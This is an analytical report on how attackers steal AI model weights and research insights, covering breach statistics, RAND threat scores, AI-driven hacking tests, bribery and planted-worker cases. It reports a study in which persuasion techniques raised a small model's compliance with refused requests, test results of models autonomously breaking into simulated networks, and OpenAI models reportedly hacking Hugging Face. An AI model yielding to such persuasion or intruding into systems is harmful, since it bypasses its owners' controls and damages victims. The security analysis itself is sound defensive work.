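Across all investigations, the two kinds of phishing and insiders together account for 23%, compared with 32% for exploits. If stolen credentials also count as a human route, the two totals are equal. Adding the websites, some of which fool visitors with fake adverts or search results, brings the human routes to 40%. Mandiant concludes that most successful intrusions "still stem from human and systemic failures", a description broad enough to include unpatched servers.

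The cloud figures need no regrouping. Phishing and insiders account for 52% of cloud intrusions and exploits for 6%, probably because the cloud provider maintains much of the software while the customer's staff still hold the logins. AI developers do much of their work on rented machines, so the cloud figures may be the better guide for them. But two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were behind much of the voice phishing, and the percentages would be quite different if either had specialised in something else.

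The general figures are also limited as evidence about AI developers because breach counts give extra weight to attacks that can be repeated against many victims. Mandiant believes at least four groups used the same flaw in a widely used SAP business program before SAP released a fix, and six more used it afterwards. Each victim they broke into counts as another exploit case, while a spy who spends a year getting hired by one company counts as a single insider case, however valuable the secrets. The counts reflect how a typical company gets breached, which is only loosely related to how a determined intelligence service would approach OpenAI or Anthropic.

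### What the "human element" includes

People who argue that humans are the weak point often cite a different DBIR figure, the share of breaches involving the "human element". That share was 62% in the 2026 edition, up from 60% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The category includes much more than breaches in which attackers deceived somebody.

DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition of Verizon's report. Credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malware in 7%. Going by the figure for social actions, deception played a part in less than a quarter of breaches. The four figures add up to 76%, more than the 60% total for the human element, because a breach can fall into more than one category. For instance, a breach in which an employee gives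 a password to a caller counts as both credential abuse and a social action. Errors may involve no attacker at all, as when someone sends a file of customer records to the wrong address.

The 62% also can't be compared directly with the 31% for exploits, because it covers breaches that involved a person at any stage, while the 31% covers only those that began with an exploit. A breach that began with an exploit and continued with a stolen password counts toward both, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other.

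### Why the two reports differ, and what both miss

Verizon pools case records from many contributors, while Mandiant reports on the clients that hired it, which tend to have serious intrusions and the money to investigate them. Technology companies were the largest group in 2025, with 17% of investigations, so Mandiant's sample may resemble AI developers somewhat more closely than Verizon's does. The 500,000-hour figure measures work done, so readers can't tell from it how many cases lie behind each percentage.

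The definitions differ too. Mandiant splits phishing by medium and has a separate category for access that one intruder passes to another, however the first intruder got in. It counts an exploit only if the flaw has a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This excludes unreported flaws and, usually, flaws in in-house software, which AI developers have a lot of. Verizon, at least in its 2025 edition, calculated how often breaches began in each way after removing those that began with an error or with an insider misusing access, so its comparison excludes bribed employees.

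Mandiant also has no category for coercion. If an employee gave up a password under threat, Mandiant would probably classify the incident as insider activity or as stolen credentials, depending on how much the investigators learned.

Both reports also count only intrusions that somebody noticed and reported, a bias that different definitions wouldn't fix. The attackers who matter most to AI developers are the hardest to notice. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that the median intrusion lasted 14 days before discovery, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences. Some intrusions of this kind must still be undiscovered. When one is discovered after four months, the records of how the intruder entered may be gone, and Mandiant's percentages exclude cases where it couldn't tell.

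The missing cases could raise either share. Good zero-days can leave almost no trace, so the exploit share may be too low. But a bribed engineer who copies files she opens every day may also leave no unusual trace, and a company that catches her may prefer to dismiss her quietly rather than call in outside investigators. Someone who gives in to a threat against his family has strong reason to keep silent. I would guess that the insider share is more understated than the exploit share, but neither report offers a way to check.

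### How AI is making exploits cheaper

AI doesn't explain much of the rise in Verizon's figures. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the DBIR's researchers attribute it mainly to companies falling behind on patching. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, the typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier, and fully fixing them took 43 days, up from 32. Mandiant likewise doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. Both datasets end before the most capable models appeared, so they can't show how those models have affected the price of an exploit.

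The best evidence on that comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results of the hardest one, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI planted no weakness for the models to find.

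OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

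*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. One of Windows' built-in defences was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest patches, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, the network was small and had none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate, which may have made it harder to break into than a real one.

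The $168 covers only the use of the model. A real attacker would also need a model without safeguards, a way to avoid the defenders and a way to move the stolen data out. If those extras multiplied the cost by a hundred, the total would be $16,800, which is still less than the asking price of the firewall exploit and far below almost any bribe that would persuade an AI engineer to risk their career. The test shows that a hardened network no longer guarantees that a software attack will be expensive. It can't show whether deceiving employees would have been cheaper for the models, because Zero Energy had no simulated employees.

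Tests on real products point the same way but are more encouraging for defenders. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, had GPT-6 Astra look for new flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite". The flaws behind a $7 million phone exploit may well be that hard to find, so prices for the most expensive exploits could hold up for a while after prices for the cheapest have collapsed.

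Attackers don't need the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. But anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's supervision, and an attacker can afford many failures at about a dollar each.

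In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC found the agents faster, more thorough and cheaper to run than human attackers working without them. It also stressed that the agents weren't using any new kind of weakness, that their activity was noisy enough to detect easily, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But agents can now find in minutes a mistake, such as a forgotten key, that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 also got in through software, in what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called an inadvertent hack.

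Making flaws easier to find also helps defenders, and which side gains more depends on how much easier it becomes. In Anderson's original example, a program has a million bugs, of which the attacker finds one a year and the defender finds 1%. If AI made both sides' testing 100 times as productive, the attacker would find 100 bugs and the defender about 63% of the total, leaving the attacker with about 37 that still work. If testing became 1,000 times as productive, the defender would find all but about 45 of the million, and the attacker would have less than a 5% chance of finding even one of those.

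So exploits could become much cheaper for some years and then very expensive. The calculation assumes that every bug is equally hard to find and that defenders fix each one as soon as they find it. The second assumption is far from true, because a full fix currently takes 43 days. AI is also making phishing and voice cloning cheaper, so a fall in the price of exploits doesn't by itself make software the cheapest route. But it does weaken the case for bribes and threats, because AI has done much less to reduce their main costs.

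### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

In his joke about the rubber hose, Ranum assumed that nobody could break good encryption mathematically. That assumption now looks less safe. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, in tests of unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Such weaknesses affect every program that uses those methods, however carefully its programmers wrote it.

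The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before announcing them. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards don't share them because they use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to those standards and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies are withholding their methods, and the statement doesn't name the algorithms. Outsiders therefore can't tell what an attack would cost, or whether it would be cheaper than getting the key from someone who has it.

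Unlike any attack on a person, a mathematical attack could leave the company nothing to detect. If the weaknesses allow decryption, a spy agency that has recorded a company's encrypted messages could read them years later without approaching anyone or touching the company's network. Moving to new standards protects later messages but not the ones already recorded. For AI developers, this matters most for algorithmic insights and less for model weights, unless the thief has already copied the weights in encrypted form. Once a company has moved to sound cryptography, an attacker who wants its new secrets must again look for a flaw in a program, a machine that holds the key or a person who can use it.

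## How do AI security analysts rank the routes?

The ranking depends on what the attacker wants to steal. For model weights, the experts behind RAND's 2024 study rated deceiving an employee at least as likely to work as any other route, whatever the attacker's resources. They rated bribery and threats as likely to work as zero-days for a crime syndicate, but less likely for an ordinary state operation. For algorithmic insights, a second RAND panel ranked human intelligence first.

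Analysts' ratings can cover attacks that have no market price and rarely appear in breach reports, such as threatening an engineer. But these ratings come from only about fifty people, and the first panel disagreed most about the human and physical routes.

### Five classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and infrastructure they can put into one operation.

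| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group or foreign intelligence agency |
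| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | Leading state, on a top-priority operation |

The budgets are upper limits. Besides money, an OC4 attacker has legal cover and can intercept communications, and an OC5 attacker also has access that a state has built up over decades. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though an insider may have no budget.

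### What a score measures

RAND scored each of its 38 routes from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single attacker has up to a 20% chance of succeeding against a single target. A 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80% and a 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for the most capable kind of attacker in the class.

An attack counts as successful here if it directly helps the attacker towards stealing the weights, even if several steps remain. If a theft takes three independent steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole theft has only a 51% chance. A company with many enemies can also be at high risk even when the score is low. If twenty amateurs each have an independent 10% chance, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

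RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, except where the route consists of overcoming a stronger defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack, though probably not equally so by every route. If it patches its software quickly but barely vets its staff, bribery would move up the ranking even if the price of a bribe stayed the same.

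The score is the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to do so despite the cost and the risk. Including willingness helps explain some odd-looking results. RAND describes seizing a facility by military force as not too difficult for a state, yet the route scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, presumably because of the enormous cost and likely retaliation. RAND also notes that even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them, but extortion scores 1 for both OC1 and OC2. RAND defines those two classes by their skill in information security, and most hobbyist hackers don't make violent threats.

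A score already allows for the attacker's fear of getting caught, so it isn't quite the p in the formula for expected net gain. Anyone who multiplied it by the value of the prize and then subtracted an expected penalty would count the penalty twice.

### How the routes compare for weights

The table gives RAND's scores for eight routes. The last column shows the budget of the weakest attacker class that scores at least 4, the lowest score at which the attack probably works.

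| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Budget at first score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Flaw the victim hasn't patched, though a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | $1 million |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | $10 million |
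| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | $1 million |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | $1 million |
| Planted staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | $1 billion |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | $1 billion |

Of the 38 routes, only social engineering has the highest score, or ties for it, in every class. Bribery and extortion have identical scores, which rise from 1 for a lone professional to 4 for a syndicate (OC3), the same as finding a zero-day. At OC4, the class that covers most foreign intelligence operations, finding a zero-day scores higher, with a better than 80% chance compared with 60–80% for bribery and extortion.

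OC5 attackers have the widest choice of routes, and the scale is too coarse to show which they would prefer. Twenty of the 38 routes score 5 for this group, including all five human-intelligence routes and all four ways of running unauthorised code.

In the 2024 scores, software routes have a higher average than human ones. The four ways of running unauthorised code average 4.5 at OC4, compared with 3.4 for the five human-intelligence routes, and they also lead in every weaker class of attacker. Counting social engineering as a human route, which RAND doesn't, raises the human average only to 3.7. However, these averages count rare methods, such as buying influence over a company through investments, as heavily as common ones. Attackers also take the best route available, not the average one, and for everyone below OC4 the best route includes deceiving somebody.

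The last column roughly indicates price, which the scores don't measure directly. Bribery, extortion and single zero-days all become likely to work at a budget somewhere between $10,000 and $1 million. The ratings therefore don't suggest that threatening an engineer is cheaper than finding a flaw, though they do suggest that tricking an engineer is. The brackets are very wide, and the classes also differ in staff and time, so the $1 billion beside planted staff is far from the cost of planting one employee. For states, the budgets are also a poor guide to the marginal cost of using tools they already have.

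The scores also count against the idea that attackers target people because they lack the resources for better methods. Of the ten routes that score above 1 for amateurs, none belongs to human intelligence, and only one, leaving a malicious device for staff to find, is physical. Nine routes score 1 for all three weaker classes of attacker but higher for at least one class of state operation (RAND reports eight in its text). Six of these are human or physical, including planted staff and armed break-ins.

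Some of the software scores are probably out of date. In 2024 RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI systems as routes whose nature could change very rapidly, but it didn't mark zero-days. Finding a zero-day scores 1 for an attacker with $1,000, yet GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into AISI's hardest test network was $168. Even allowing for that test's easy conditions, the gap between amateurs and syndicates on the software rows is probably much smaller now.

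### How reliable the 2024 scores are

RAND's 32 interviewees included 14 senior staff from leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six government security specialists, six security industry experts and four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations. Only two specialised in insider threats. RAND asked the experts for estimates, showed them draft scores and then held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, so some scores may depend on a few opinions. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not mathematical averages.

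RAND disregarded ratings that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't use a route it had already used several times. This was reasonable, but it tends to push scores up, because an absence of known attacks can't prove that a route is infeasible and so can't rule out a high rating. RAND thinks the larger danger is underestimating the threat. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

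The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on human intelligence, physical access, supply chains and unusual ways of reaching data, such as picking up signals that leak from equipment. They also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. Both kinds of disagreement affect the scores for bribery and extortion by states. The score table gives no range for each score, so the one-point lead of zero-days over bribery at OC4 could easily be noise. The experts agreed more about insiders in general, and most considered them a significant source of risk.

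The scores also mostly assume a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that a company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. Such a government can threaten people openly, which the extortion scores don't cover.

### Why people matter more for insights

A company can keep its model's weights on a few guarded servers. Many employees use the model, but few need to read the full weights, so the company can give the rest an interface that answers queries without letting them copy the weights. But as RAND pointed out in 2024, researchers and engineers need to know the architecture to do their jobs, and one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere.

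Someone speaking at 150 words a minute gets through about 27 kilobytes of text in a 30-minute call, which may be enough to explain a valuable training technique. Reading two terabytes of weights aloud at that speed would take about 4,200 years. Some insights are too long for a call, such as the training pipelines Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention, which take tens of thousands of lines of code, but even those would fill only a few megabytes.

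They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. An insight's exposure depends on its complexity, how many people need it, where they keep it and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model. A single technique may exist in code on several laptops, in a design document, in a chat thread and in the memories of everyone who worked on it. A company can remove many routes to its weights at once by forbidding staff to keep them on laptops, but it can't remove insights from employees' memories.

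Overhearing a meeting or glimpsing a screen might give a weight thief a password, which is one step in a long operation, but it can give someone after an insight everything they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. The information wasn't specifically about AI, but the experiments show how little equipment such an attack needs.

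The two lists of routes reflect this difference. Between the 2024 and 2026 studies, the number of routes in the four conventional digital categories fell from 15 to 10, while the number involving human intelligence, physical access, or surveillance and other unusual access to data rose from 15 to 25. These counts aren't a ranking, though, since an analyst can split one method into three.

Stealing weights and stealing insights partly overlap. Researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques that went into a model.

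### What the second panel found

In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran a two-day workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended and ten more contributed to separately. They also interviewed eight experts individually. Three of the twenty specialised in human-intelligence attacks, and only one was listed as an AI researcher. Most of the others worked in security engineering, security leadership or hardware security.

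The workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. The experts also judged several routes feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including:

- social engineering
- exposed credentials
- badly configured systems
- former employees
- compromised software that the company builds on.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these routes depend mainly on the defender's mistakes and need little technical skill. If an employee leaves a password in public code, an amateur only has to find it. A former employee may pass on a technique without realising it was secret, because it has become part of how they think about the job.

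Only one item on that list, former employees, counts as human intelligence in the study's classification. Configuration errors and compromised software are largely technical. The experts rated software supply chains highly feasible for every class of attacker, whereas the 2024 panel had given the equivalent route a 1 for amateurs. Part of the change may be due to the target, since a malicious software package on one researcher's laptop could expose an insight without reaching the weights.

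The summary of the 2026 study goes further than the list and describes human-intelligence threats in general as highly feasible for all five classes. Much of the experts' concern was about employees who let something slip at a conference or a social event, so this doesn't mean an amateur could easily bribe or blackmail an engineer. Accidental leaks can cost an attacker almost nothing, but the attacker can't control what leaks or when. An attacker who needs one particular training method may still have to recruit someone who knows it.

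The 2026 scores also measure something different from the 2024 ones. Each expert answered yes or no on whether a route was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean only that most of the experts considered the attack possible. Suppose all twenty experts thought an attack would work 30% of the time and called that feasible. The route would score 2 on the old scale and presumably 5 on the new one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the full scores are in an appendix, but that appendix is about dividing secrets among separate teams and contains no scores. Outsiders therefore can't check how far ahead human intelligence was, or compare bribery with zero-days as they can for weights.

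The experts' professions also seem to have affected their views. Some of those with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know about attacks that never became public, but they may also overrate the methods they spent their careers on. A panel with a different mix of professions could well have ranked the routes differently.

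### Other analysts

Analysts outside RAND tend to warn about several routes at once without scoring them against each other. Some focus instead on what an attacker would steal. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay on the race to build superintelligence, treats the weights as a single file whose theft would let a rival match decades of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any one model. Readers will worry more about servers if they prioritize weights and more about staff if they prioritize insights.

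*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, covers physical security first in its chapter on data centres, and personnel security before cybersecurity in its chapter on AI developers. The order of headings is weak evidence of a ranking, but it shows that Harris and Harris don't regard the problem as mainly one of software.

Their more specific warnings don't settle the ranking either. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that they concluded Chinese human and signals intelligence probably already gives China access to American model weights and architectures. Because that conclusion covers both recruiting people and intercepting communications, it doesn't show which works better. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds two incidents that Harris and Harris learned of while talking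 to officials and data-centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading US company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack targeted a single component whose loss would have shut a similar facility for months. Without the names of the companies or the component, outsiders can't check either account.

War on the Rocks also reports, from the Gladstone study, that some attacks could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. That is about twice the budget of RAND's lone professional and a small fraction of a syndicate's. But RAND's scores cover only theft, so an attack that ranks low for stealing weights could still be a cheap way to stop a company from using them.

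## How do attackers deceive, bribe or plant staff?

Attackers usually spend little to deceive, bribe or plant staff. In the best-documented cases, they began a deception with a phone call, bribed call-centre workers, and made money from planted employees because the victims paid them salaries. The damage sometimes reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Two cases at AI companies, Google and OpenAI, involve engineers who already worked there. A jury has convicted the Google engineer, and the OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial. All of these attacks were discovered, so they may have been clumsier than those that went undetected.

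### Impersonating an employee

A company's help desk resets passwords for employees who can't log in. An attacker who convinces a help desk worker that they are an employee gets a working login without finding a software flaw.

In April 2025 criminals broke into the computer systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S). Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that they got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving another company. Press reports said the intruders had deceived a help desk run by a contractor, Tata Consultancy Services. The contractor said nobody had breached its own systems. The attackers stole customer data and crippled M&S's computers with ransomware, software that encrypts files until the victim pays. M&S stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. In May 2025 it estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit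 by about £300 million, before insurance and other savings.

Nobody outside the gang knows what the attack cost. A phone call is almost free, but somebody had to collect the employee's details that Norman said the impersonator had, and the gang also needed ransomware and people who could use it.

A caller may not always need to be convincing. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, in July 2025 over an attack two years earlier. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff gave a caller new login details without checking who he was, and puts its losses at $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not for cybersecurity.

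These cases are better evidence about disabling a company than about stealing from an AI developer. A ransomware gang reveals itself as soon as it has enough control to do damage. Someone stealing model weights would also have to get the data out unnoticed, and deceiving staff over the phone doesn't make that any easier.

### Phishing emails written by AI

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI can automate personalised phishing. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The first got ordinary spam, and the second got emails that human experts had written for each recipient. The third got emails from an AI system that researched the recipient online and wrote the message by itself. The fourth got AI-written emails that a human had checked and could correct.

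| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the three higher figures have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. The trial therefore shows that personal emails worked much better than spam, but not whether AI matched the experts. It also used models from 2024, which are now far out of date. The cost result has probably held up better. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the attacker has many targets.

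A later trial got a much lower figure. In 2025 Heiding and the news agency Reuters had several popular chatbots write phishing emails and sent a selection to 108 older volunteers. Reuters reported in *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* that about 11% clicked, which is only around a dozen people. The emails weren't based on research into each recipient, which may explain much of the difference from 54%. The trial also had no comparison group that received emails written by people.

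The topic of a phishing email can matter more than who writes it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link about updating their email password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

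Even the lower rate is good enough for many attackers. If 50 employees each have an independent 1.8% chance of clicking, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them does. However, a click alone usually isn't enough for a breach, because the victim also has to type in a password or open a file. One of the other 49 employees could also stop the attack by reporting the email.

### Cloned voices

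Software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought both were the same speaker about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified clones only about 60% of the time when asked whether a single recording was real or artificial. Someone who gets an unexpected call from a manager is probably less alert than a volunteer who knows that some of the voices are fake.

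The largest known loss came from faked video as well as sound. In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in which the finance director and other colleagues were all fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

An attack on the security company Wiz later that year failed. Dozens of employees received a voice message that seemed to come from the chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, and was meant to get their login details. The attackers had cloned his voice from a public talk, probably very cheaply. Rappaport gets nervous on stage and speaks differently there, so the staff noticed that the message didn't sound the way he does at work.

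### AI agents can also be talked round

Companies increasingly give AI agents access to documents, calendars and code. An attacker may be able to persuade an agent to do something its owner has forbidden, much as a caller might persuade help desk staff.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested human persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025). In 28,000 conversations, they asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse. In some conversations, they used one of seven principles of persuasion, such as appealing to authority or first getting agreement to something minor. In matched controls, they made the same request without the principle. The model complied in 72.0% of the persuasive conversations and 33.3% of the controls.

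The principles didn't all work equally well, and a pilot with the larger GPT-4o found a smaller effect. Both models are old now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The model also had no access to anything, and a company can limit what an agent can do, whatever someone persuades it to try.

The experiment matters here mainly because persuading a model avoids some of the difficulties of persuading a person. An attacker can't rehearse a bribe, but if a company's agent runs on a publicly available model, he can practise deceiving another copy as often as he likes. A message that works once may work on every company that uses the same model, so he can test and reuse it like a software exploit. But the company can keep a complete record of what people asked the agent, which it rarely has for its staff.

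### Bribing the support staff

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, described a case of bribery in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2025. According to the filing, an attacker paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the US to copy information from Coinbase's internal systems. The information included customers' names, addresses, identity documents and account balances, but no passwords or private keys. The attacker emailed Coinbase on 11 May, claiming to have customer data and demanding money to keep it private.

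The thieves could use the customer data they obtained through bribery to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest. It said 69,461 customers were affected. In its filing, Coinbase estimated that repairing the damage and reimbursing customers would cost $180 million to $400 million.

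The filing doesn't give the price of the bribes. Customers suing TaskUs, which provided some of the support staff, allege that one employee in India received $200 for each photograph of a customer's data. At $200 per customer, the data on all 69,461 customers would have cost the attacker about $14 million, a small fraction of the damage. The true total may be far lower or higher, since a court hasn't tested the allegation and other workers may have charged a different price.

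Bribery worked well here for reasons that don't apply equally to AI engineers. Support workers are often badly paid, there are many of them, and each needs to see customers' data to do the job. The attacker could use any of them, so if one refused, the attacker could try another. An attacker who wants an unreleased training method may have only a dozen people to approach, all of them well paid.

Criminals also misjudge whom to bribe. In the summer of 2025 someone claiming to represent the ransomware gang Medusa approached Joe Tidy, the BBC's cybersecurity correspondent, and offered him 15% of any ransom if he let the gang in through his laptop. The offer later rose to 25%, with about $55,000 in bitcoin as a deposit. The gang seems to have believed that he had high-level access to the BBC's systems. Tidy consulted his editors and wrote about the approach. The gang hadn't paid him anything,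 so it lost little, but the attempt put the BBC on guard.

Ransomware gangs can keep a bribe cheap by offering an insider a share of the ransom, because they pay only if the attack succeeds. This is less useful to a spy, who has no ransom to share and whose own government may be the only buyer for the stolen information.

### Workers planted by North Korea

North Korea makes money by planting IT workers in Western companies. The workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and helpers in the US receive the company laptops and keep them running. The workers log in through these laptops from abroad, while their employers think they are at home in the US.

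The US Department of Justice has prosecuted several of the helpers. Christina Chapman, who ran such a "laptop farm" at her house in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The scheme used 68 stolen American identities to get work at 309 US companies, including a major television network and a Silicon Valley technology company, and brought in more than $17 million, an average of about $55,000 per company.

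The employer pays the attacker before he has stolen anything, so such an operation has a negative cost in the formula for expected net gain. The salary may be all he wants. RAND's low scores for planted staff are for stealing model weights, which is much harder than getting hired. Remote work has made getting hired far cheaper than planting an agent used to be, because the agent doesn't have to move to the target country or pass as a native for years.

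Some of the workers also steal. In June 2025 the department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states, along with several prosecutions. One indictment accuses four North Koreans of using jobs at two cryptocurrency companies to steal more than $900,000. Another describes a scheme that placed workers at more than 100 US companies and caused losses of at least $3 million. In that scheme, someone abroad accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and took data subject to US export controls.

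In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described North Korean workers who used its model Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do their jobs. Some appeared unable to write code or professional English without it. North Korea once had to train such workers for years, but AI reduces the need for both training and talent.

Most of these workers filled ordinary remote programming jobs, where the employer may never meet the applicant. The method would be much riskier for a job that requires office work, in-person interviews or a background check, and the applicant would also have to be good enough to compete for it. These cases therefore don't show that North Korea can easily plant someone near a leading model's weights.

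### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The case at OpenAI began with an employee, but nobody has shown that anyone planted or paid him. The account below consists largely of allegations by prosecutors and the FBI, and the defendant, Abdulrahman Alfozan, has pleaded not guilty.

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 after working at Meta and other American technology companies. Between 17 August and 16 September 2026, according to the complaint, he used an internal AI tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. He asked which rooms could hold six or more people and where executives met each other and outside partners. Gioino (2026) reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that the FBI believes he chose the room based on the answers. Executives used the room for internal meetings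 and to brief government officials and business partners, and only they and their assistants could book it.

The complaint alleges that in late September somebody used an account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask another chatbot for help building a recording device. Prosecutors attribute the requests to Alfozan and haven't charged her. They say he hid the recorder behind the room's television on or about 28 September. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded him near the room on ten days that month.

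OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. The company left a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. Staff had already removed the device. The same day he left a bag in a printer room, and security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second circuit board of the same type. OpenAI dismissed him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

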